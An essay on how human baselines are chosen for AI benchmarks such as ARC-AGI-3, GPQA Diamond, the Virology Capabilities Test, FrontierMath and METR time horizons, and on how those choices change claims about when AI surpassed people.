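ARC Prize recruited members of the public without regard to their skill at puzzles and tested them at a centre in San Francisco. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, 135 of which were included. People got one try at each game, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes. According to the paper, ten people tried each game and at least two had to finish every level.

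Typical results on the 25 public games are well below the any-solver score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of these games, of which only 145 (42%) were completed. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. The paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, so the completion rate on the hidden games is probably lower.

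A model's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as how many levels it finishes. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. A small bonus for beating the baseline can make up for a slow level in the same game.

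ARC Prize has changed which player's run supplies the "human actions" in this formula. At launch, it used the second-best of the ten first-time players. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid relying on an outlier. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level, because a lucky early choice in at least one level could lead to an action count that other players could not match.

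Suppose ten people try a level and five finish it, taking 20, 24, 30, 40 and 50 actions. The old baseline is 24 actions and the new one is 30. A model that takes 30 actions scores 64% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

The new baseline is still stronger than the word "median" suggests, because it includes only the people who finished the level. In the example, the third-best of ten people sets the standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the model used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. But if fewer than half of the players completed a level, the median tested human didn't finish it, so the model beat a stronger standard than the phrase implies.

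These rules make the headline comparison at launch misleading. The paper's abstract contrasts humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with frontier AI systems, which scored below 1%. The human figure counts a game as solved if any two people finished it, however many actions they took, while the AI figure is the squared efficiency of one model. Under the AI's scoring rule, most human participants would have scored well below 100%, because they didn't finish their games and the last levels carry the most weight.

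Different scoring could have changed the size of the human lead in March 2026, but it could not have put a model ahead. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finished should have earned roughly 4% or more. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall, so it must have failed most of the levels.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

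By November 2026, AI had gone from under 1% to a perfect score, but only in one of two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the history when it gets too long.

In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup was holding its models back. ARC Prize now reports both results:

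| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard scores for the two November models come from Faisal.

The adapted setup seems closer to how people played, since a person remembers why they made their last move. ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a more consistent way to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This is a good reason to use the standard setup for ranking models, but a weaker one for deciding whether a model has caught up with people.

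The choice of baseline moves the date at which AI caught up by a different amount in each version:

| Human baseline | Human score | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, average online participant | 64% | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1, better of two testers | 98% | by June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, average participant | about 53% or lower | December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2, at least two solvers per puzzle | 100% | not yet (95.8%) |
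| ARC-AGI-3, share of public games finished | 42% | by September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, efficiency of the median finisher | 100% | November 2026, adapted setup only |

### Do humans score 100%?

The any-solver rule is a good way to choose puzzles. If two people independently solve a puzzle they have never seen, it is solvable, however many others failed. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a solver has to get every cell of the answer grid right, and ARC Prize aimed to reject any ARC-AGI-3 level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. An average can't show that every puzzle is solvable, because a human average of 50% might mean that everyone can solve half of the puzzles or that half are broken.

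LeGris and colleagues distinguish competence (whether any person can solve a puzzle) from performance (how well people typically do). They expect measures of competence to be more durable, because performance varies with pay, time pressure and recruitment.

The objection is that "every puzzle is solvable" becomes "humans score 100%" on a leaderboard, beside the scores of individual models. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calls that leaderboard misleading, and its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 semi-private puzzles. Participants attempted about 33 answer grids each on average, so the 100% combines many people's successes on different puzzles. Counting a question as solved if at least two people solved it raised the human score from 64% to 80% in the invented example of five people and ten questions, and the same rule raises the score by nearly 50 points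 on ARC-AGI-2.

People working together might score 100%, since anyone can check a proposed rule against the example grids. But ARC Prize tested its participants individually and hasn't published a test of teams.

ARC Prize's own description of its claim is narrower than the leaderboard's. Its "core claim" is that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans", with at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finishing it, and typically five or more. The public data support this, since 16 of the 25 games had at least five finishers. This answers the charge that the 100% is false, but it doesn't justify comparing that figure directly with one model's score.

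The remaining disagreement is partly about what AGI means. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If "a human" means any human, a puzzle that two people in ten can solve and AI can't is evidence of a gap, and the average participant's score is irrelevant. But many readers will take "humans 100%, AI 54%" to mean that an ordinary person would beat the AI, which was probably already false on ARC-AGI-2 when a model first scored 54%.

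## Specialist exams: GPQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and FrontierMath

ARC-AGI puzzles require no special knowledge, so ARC Prize could test members of the public. Most adults would do little better than guess on an exam in virology or algebraic geometry. Evaluators need experts for such exams, and the human score depends on who counts as an expert and which questions each one gets. A number theorist, for example, may be no better than a good undergraduate at a problem in topology.

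### GPQA: several scores for "PhD level"

GPQA, from 2023, is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written so that a web search won't easily give the answer. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. According to labindex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, specialists got 65% of the questions in their own field right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access. Testing only people from other fields would therefore have nearly halved the human baseline, to nine points above guessing.

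Some of the specialists' errors were clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Discounting those raises their score to 74%. The higher figure helps show whether the questions have defensible answers, but it is too high for a baseline because nobody discounts similar mistakes by a model.

Most published AI results on GPQA use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The main criterion for including a question was that the specialists who checked it got it right and most of the non-specialists got it wrong. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous or overly easy questions, but it inflates the same specialists' score on the questions that remain.

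For example, suppose two specialists check each question. Each has an 85% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, for an average of 65%. If the creators keep only the questions that both specialists got right, those two people score 100% on what is left, while new specialists would score about 76%. New specialists would score above 65% because the selection removed many of the harder questions. The original two score another 24 points higher through luck, because the selection kept the questions they guessed correctly and removed the ones they guessed wrong.

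The real effect was smaller, because the creators also accepted some questions that a specialist had got wrong but later recognised as their own mistake. The specialists who checked the questions scored 81.3% on Diamond. OpenAI later recruited its own experts with PhDs, who had not helped choose the questions and scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Selection probably explains much of that gap of more than 11 points, but OpenAI's experts could also have been less closely matched to the questions or less motivated.

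Selecting the Diamond questions had the opposite effect on the non-specialists' scores, because the creators removed many of the questions that non-specialists got right. Their 34% on the full test is therefore too high for Diamond. Yet Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of the tests the firm runs on AI models, gives human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-specialists on the 198 Diamond questions. A reader could easily find three different "expert" scores for the same subset.

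The date at which AI became "PhD-level" depends on which figure is used. All the AI scores here are from Diamond:

| Human score | Who scored it | An AI score above it |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Specialists, full test | 73.3% (o1-preview, September 2024) |
| Just under 70% | OpenAI's PhDs, Diamond | 73.3% (o1-preview, September 2024) |
| 74% | Specialists, full test, clear mistakes discounted | 77.3% (o1, September 2024) |
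| 81.3% | Specialists who checked the questions, Diamond | 84.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) |

The first three AI scores come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced that o1 was the first model to surpass the PhDs the company had recruited. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, had scored 50.6%. The 74% line falls between the scores of o1-preview and o1. With one answer per question, o1-preview scored 73.3%, just below the line, but a majority vote of 64 answers raised its score to 78.3%.

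Epoch AI ran the 2025 models itself, and in its results some still did not clearly exceed the highest human baseline, 81.3%. GPT-5 scored 84.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.8%, but both margins of error included 81.3%. Grok 4 scored 87.0%, which was above 81.3% by more than its margin of error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 73.2%, above OpenAI's baseline for PhDs but eight points below the creators' 81.3%.

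An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If the PhDs scored about 70% in every subject, o1 was far ahead of the physicists, roughly level with the biologists and behind the chemists. OpenAI wrote that the result didn't mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

None of these human scores is close to those of today's best models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first as of September 2026, with 95.45%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. Labindex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the 198 questions, or 16, may be invalid, while a score of 95.45% means nine wrong answers. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes GPQA this way: "by now it's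 clearly saturated".

### The Virology Capabilities Test: the share of experts beaten

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, covers practical laboratory problems. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners recruited virologists to write questions from their own work. The virologists had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The team then dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 of more than 500.

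For the human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists named the areas they knew best and answered questions on those. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test.

Those two percentages cover different questions, so SecureBio also compared each virologist with each model on the questions that the virologist had answered. It then reported the share of virologists that the model beat:

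| Model | Score on the whole test | Virologists beaten |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |

By the same measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. Google released it in February 2024, more than a year before the test was published.

This comparison is fair to the humans, because a model gains nothing from knowing about areas that a particular virologist never claimed to know. But although Claude beat 75% of the virologists, the other quarter weren't necessarily better than Claude. Suppose every virologist would get 22% right on a very long test and a model would get 34%. If each virologist answered only 20 questions, about a quarter of them would tie with the model or beat it through luck. Real virologists surely differ in skill, but short question sets make them look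 more different than they are.

In a later round of SecureBio's testing, on a different biology exam, a model outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

The human average of 22.1% on the VCT also sounds worse than it is, because test-takers must pick all the correct statements from a list and none of the others. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time could be a useful colleague, but would get a whole five-statement question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵).

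No published study seems to have measured how a team of virologists would do. The same simplified model gives a rough idea, and shows that the result would depend heavily on how the team combined its answers. Suppose that the members work separately and their errors are independent:

| | Majority vote on whole answers | Majority vote on each statement |
|---|---|---|
| One virologist | 22% | 22% |
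| Three virologists | 13% | 40% |
| Five virologists | 8% | 54% |

A majority vote on whole answers makes the team worse than one member because each member is more likely to be wrong than right, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Picking the most common answer would help, since wrong answers would vary, but voting on each statement makes much better use of what the members know. With votes on each statement, three virologists would come close to o3, and five would beat it easily.

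These team scores are optimistic, because virologists learn from the same papers and supervisors and so will share some mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, five virologists would be worth only 2.3 independent judges. Still, the calculation shows that a model can beat 94% of virologists individually without beating a small group of them.

A small group is also the more realistic alternative in many laboratories. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's post recalls showing images and notebook pages to several colleagues for advice during a PhD, and says the VCT simulates exactly this experience. The individual score better represents a researcher with no such colleagues, or someone who wants to misuse virology and can't safely ask around. The second case is the one that worries people who test for dangerous capabilities.

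SecureBio explains that each question represents "a few virologists' consensus" on how to solve a problem, so the answer key is a pooled judgment and the 22.1% measures how often one virologist agrees with a small group of others. In SecureBio's interpretation, language models do well because they have absorbed what many experts wrote, and so reproduce the wisdom of the crowd. If that is right, the headline comparison is between something like a crowd and one person.

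The models' lead doesn't depend on the images. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions. But all of this is evidence about written advice, because neither the models nor the virologists carried out an experiment for the test, although *TIME* headlined its report *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

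By April 2026, AI models had outscored every virologist who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test, so using the best virologist as the baseline instead of the average one no longer changed the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done this before a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, also above every virologist. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the same month, scored 57.4%. A team baseline could still change the result, since these scores are close to the optimistic estimate for five virologists.

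It is unclear how much higher a good score should be. SecureBio noticed a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and began considering how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard.

### SciPredict: a specialist for each question

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using experimental results as its answer key. Its 405 questions come from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for the outcome.

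Sehwag and colleagues also matched experts to questions more closely than GPQA did. They divided the questions into 33 subfields and gave each question to a specialist in its subfield. Three-quarters of these experts had doctorates, and none had helped to write the questions, which avoids the selection effect in GPQA Diamond.

The experts still got only about 20% right, while the 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and failed all the others would score 10% to 13% on average. Poor matching of experts to questions is unlikely to explain the low human score, because even specialists often can't predict a new result in their own subfield.

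Matching questions closely to each expert's specialty gives people their best chance, but the resulting 20% score combines the work of many people. No single scientist could match it across all 33 subfields. The model had to answer questions in every subfield, so a model that ties with this composite has far more breadth than any of the experts, even if it is no better than the right expert on any one question.

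The average also doesn't show what the experts did best, which was judging which outcomes they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Among advisers with the same average accuracy, one who knows when to be confident is much more useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip.

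If experts got 80% of the highly predictable questions right and at least 5% of the rest, their overall score of 20% means those questions made up at most about a fifth of the total.

The models did better on the questions that the experts rated as more predictable. A laboratory could therefore ask a specialist which of a model's predictions to trust, and might do better than by relying on either alone. Sehwag and colleagues tested models no newer than late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so their results may understate how accurate current models are and how well their confidence predicts whether they are right.

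### FrontierMath: eight teams and 23 problems

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, held a contest at MIT in 2025 to get a human baseline. Unlike GPQA, the VCT and SciPredict, the contest tested people in teams.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the contest, in which about 40 people competed in eight teams of four or five. Participants were exceptional undergraduates or people who had, or were working towards, graduate degrees in mathematics. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000, and the other participants received $150 each.

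Epoch AI chose problems to suit the participants because it wanted the contest to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. Seven were general problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt, and 16 were advanced problems in four subjects the participants knew: topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The full FrontierMath benchmark covers many more subjects, and Epoch AI thought it very likely that AI's breadth of knowledge already let it surpass people there.

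The AI system was OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, with one attempt per problem:

| | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 26% | 6 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team by less than one problem, and the strongest teams beat it by one. Epoch AI reasonably treats the model and the teams as roughly equal. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which is a possible conflict of interest. Google doesn't have that access, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini, which is some reassurance.

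The 35% is an any-solver score, like the 100% for ARC-AGI, but it is better justified here. None of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so a team could fail a topology problem because it had no topologist. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it partly corrects for this. But it also gives the humans up to eight chances at problems that every team had the knowledge to solve, while the model had one. Epoch AI therefore estimates human performance on the contest at 20% to 30%, between the two figures.

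It would be fairer to compare the any-team score with the model's score over eight attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports such results for GPT-5 on the main benchmark. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one attempt, 43% in at least one of eight attempts, and 46% in at least one of 32. If o4-mini had improved by the same proportion over eight attempts, its score would have risen from 22% to about 33%, close to the teams' 35%. Its position relative to the humans might therefore have been similar whether Epoch AI compared single attempts or the best of eight.

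### Adjusting the contest to the full benchmark

The contest had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI also estimated how the teams would have done on the benchmark's normal mix:

| Difficulty | Share of contest | Share of full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (about undergraduate level) | 17% | 20% |
| Tier 2 (about graduate level) | 13% | 40% |
| Tier 3 (about research level) | 70% | 40% |

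It calculated the score for each tier and weighted it by the tier's share of the full benchmark:

adjusted score = 0.2 × Tier 1 score + 0.4 × Tier 2 score + 0.4 × Tier 3 score

This raised the average team score from 19% to about 30% and the any-team score from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath was between 30% and 50%.

The adjusted score depends heavily on the contest's three Tier 2 problems (13% of 23), which determine 40% of it. Solving one more of them would add 13 points, compared with 2.5 for one more of the 16 Tier 3 problems.

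Epoch AI also found that the adjustment predicts a score of about 37% for o4-mini on the full benchmark, where the model actually scored 19%. The easier contest problems may have been unusually easy for their tiers. If the adjustment overstated the human scores by the same factor, they would fall to about 15% for the average team and 27% for any team, and o4-mini would again land between them. The range of 30% to 50% is therefore weak evidence of the human level, and the comparison on the contest problems themselves is more trustworthy.

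Time limits may have held the human scores down. Even a team that divided up the problems had only about 50 to 60 minutes of one person's time for each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest ones take several days. The model needed about five to 20 minutes per problem. The contest is a reasonable guide to what good mathematicians can do in an afternoon, but specialists with a week for each problem might have solved most of them.

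### Where models stand on FrontierMath

Epoch AI predicted that AI would "unambiguously" exceed its range by the end of 2025. According to Todd, the top score by then was 40%, well above the average team's but still inside the range. By September 2026 it was 94%, higher than every human figure from the contest, including the most generous adjusted one. The choice of human baseline therefore now affects only when AI is said to have overtaken people.

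The later scores aren't directly comparable with those from the contest, because Epoch AI has since corrected the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

If a third of the contest problems were also broken, nobody could have scored much above 65%, and the average team's 4.4 solutions would have been about 29% of the sound problems. Excluding the broken problems would raise o4-mini's share in the same proportion, so the errors probably didn't change who won, but they would make the absolute scores look too low. Errors in FrontierMath may also explain part of the earlier finding that more than 30% of it was out of reach for 2025 models, since some of those problems had no correct answer.

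Epoch AI has also begun to test models on *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but for which a program can check a proposed solution. The average mathematician, the best one and all of them together score zero because the collection includes only unsolved problems, just as humans score 100% on ARC-AGI because it includes only tasks that people have solved.

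## Long software and research tasks: successful attempts and the best of several

The FrontierMath contest took one afternoon, but many software and research tasks take days, and evaluators can rarely afford to have a large group of skilled people do each one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. The human baseline for long tasks therefore comes from a few people, and it depends heavily on how well they know the project and which of their attempts count.

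### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts, not the time the model spends working. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

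*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, ranging from choices that take a second or two to projects that take 30 hours. For all but the shortest tasks, METR contracted professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On most tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people.

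METR rates each task by the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 8, or two hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.3 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts models' success better.

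The next step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon would therefore be half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

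### What happens to failed attempts

METR leaves failed attempts out of the average. For the largest group of tasks, it kept 286 of about 460 attempts, dropping failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of banned AI tools. On the longer tasks, people often failed more than half the time.

Dropping failed attempts makes a task look too short if the people who failed would have needed longer. Suppose four people try a task, and two finish it in two and three hours. The other two give up but would have finished in 12 and 16 hours. The successful attempts give a rating of 2.4 hours, while all four would have given 5.8. A model that solves this task gets credit for a task less than half as long, so its estimated time horizon is too low. Because failures are most common on long tasks, METR may also be understating how fast models improve.

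However, many of the failures were probably due more to METR's payment scheme than to the tasks. Like the people who tested ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, contractors could earn more by abandoning a hard task and starting another. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the contractors' own results, the human time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, so by this measure it outperformed the people who set its baseline. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low.

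The true effect of failed human attempts on models' time horizons probably lies between the estimates we would get by ignoring the failures and by taking them all at face value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A ten-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours. This is a modest change, since models have recently gained that much in one or two months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

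Failed attempts matter far more if the horizon is defined as the task length at which a model's success rate drops to the human success rate. People failed so many of METR's long tasks that a model's rate may drop to theirs only at extreme task lengths, if at all. This can produce absurd results, such as the horizon of more than 800,000 years in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes. That assumption changes the post's estimate of when AI reaches human level much less, from early to late 2026.

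### Newcomers and maintainers

METR's contractors see each task for the first time. Most professionals work on projects they already know, and this can make them much faster. Kwa and colleagues tested the difference on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. They timed four issues with both a contractor and one of the staff who maintain the code:

| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's solution |
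|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | ready to use |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | needed changes first |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | ready to use |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | usable, with small flaws |

The paper reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to fix the same issues. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. Judged by the maintainer's time, it was one of the easiest tasks, but the models never completed it in 30 runs. Across the issues, models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

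If people who know the project would finish every task in a fifth of the time, every *t* in the formula would be five times smaller, but the models would still succeed and fail on the same tasks. The best-fitting *h* would therefore also be five times smaller, so a ten-hour time horizon would become two hours. With an 18-fold difference, it would become 33 minutes.

This fivefold difference is about 2.3 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, a model would reach ten hours of a maintainer's work about 16 months after it reached ten hours of a newcomer's. At the late-2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be a little over eight months. Familiarity with the project therefore matters much more than the treatment of failed attempts.

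Four issues are too few to give a reliable ratio, and three of them took the maintainer only five minutes. A newcomer has to get to know the code even for a small job, so the ratio is probably lower for a project that takes a week. METR also designs most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, whereas these issues needed more. Dividing by five is therefore a way for readers to adapt a horizon to their own workplace, not a correction to METR's measurements. However, the contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which has the opposite effect of making tasks look shorter.

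If the ratio does shrink as tasks get longer, the choice of people also affects the measured speed of progress. SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from public software projects, comes with time estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days with those estimates, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks with 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues think the difference arises partly because the estimates fall furthest below contractors' times on the easiest bugs. This makes the early, weaker models look worse than they would on METR's scale, and the later improvement look faster.

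### Longer horizons, fewer measured times

As models improved, METR needed longer tasks, and it had human times for fewer of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set with 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the other 26. If a task estimated at 20 hours really takes ten, every model that completes it gets too much credit.

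The estimates became very uncertain near the top of the range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6 also leaves out some of the uncertainty about how long people take. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

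METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives public models' results on them. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

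METR's usual contractors have no history on the project, so the time a task takes depends on who does it. If a newcomer takes five times as long as a maintainer, a task that takes the newcomer a 40-hour week would take the maintainer eight hours.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

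The long horizons also apply to work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

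### RE-Bench: one long attempt or several short ones

RE-Bench, which METR researchers introduced in 2024, has seven machine-learning tasks with no fixed endpoint. One task is to make a training script run as fast as possible, and another is to repair a damaged language model as well as possible. METR gave people eight hours and told them to get the highest score they could. Participants could use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores.

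When METR includes RE-Bench tasks in its time horizons, it rates each one at eight hours and counts a model as successful if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. The horizons therefore mix two human baselines. The RE-Bench average includes people who did badly, which lowers the score a model needs, while for most other tasks METR leaves such people out.

Tasks like these suit best-of-*k* comparisons because anyone can run several versions of a program and keep the fastest. An evaluator can make the comparison fair by giving both sides the same total time. Eight hours could then mean one long attempt or the best of four two-hour attempts.

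The invented example below shows how much this choice matters. In two hours, an AI agent has a 50% chance of success on 60% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. More time helps it only a little. A person has a 10% chance of success after two hours, but after eight hours each person has a 50% chance on every task, independently of the other people.

| Total time per task | Agent, one attempt | Agent, best of several two-hour attempts | People, best of several attempts of up to eight hours |
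|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30% | 30% (*k* = 1) | 10% (*k* = 1) |
| 8 hours | 40% | 56% (*k* = 4) | 50% (*k* = 1) |
| 32 hours | 45% | 60% (*k* = 16) | 94% (*k* = 4) |

With two hours, the agent easily beats the person. With eight hours, it wins if it makes four short attempts and loses if it makes a single long one. With 32 hours, people win by a wide margin. Four people bring different ideas to a task, while 16 runs of the same agent keep failing on the same 40% of tasks. An evaluator who tested only one of these time budgets could report a clear win for either side, depending on the budget chosen.

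Repeated attempts by a real model also succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited attempts would therefore have raised its score from about half to about two-thirds. If each attempt had instead had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, eight attempts per task would have solved more than 99% of them.

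Agents have since become better at using long budgets, so people's advantage there has probably shrunk. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models up to 40 hours of computing time to improve a solution. Older models such as o1 often made little progress after their first solution and kept adjusting its settings. After 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their solution, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

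Some of METR's newer work includes no unaided people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a training script, a task much like one in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This kind of comparison shows how much a better model helps a person, but not how far the model is ahead of a person working alone.

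### TasteVal: the best expert attempt on each task

TasteVal measures the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which is one part of what researchers call taste. It has eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing the training data for a language model. The person or model being tested only describes the experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes and runs the code. This keeps differences in programming skill from affecting the comparison.

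Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their task. The experts were paid for four to 16 hours of reading before they began, and each wrote a short review of the field. Many expert baselines rely instead on what people already remember about a topic. These experts knew only roughly what the problem would be. Their preparation made them less like METR's newcomers, although nobody could be as familiar with a new task as a maintainer is with old code. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

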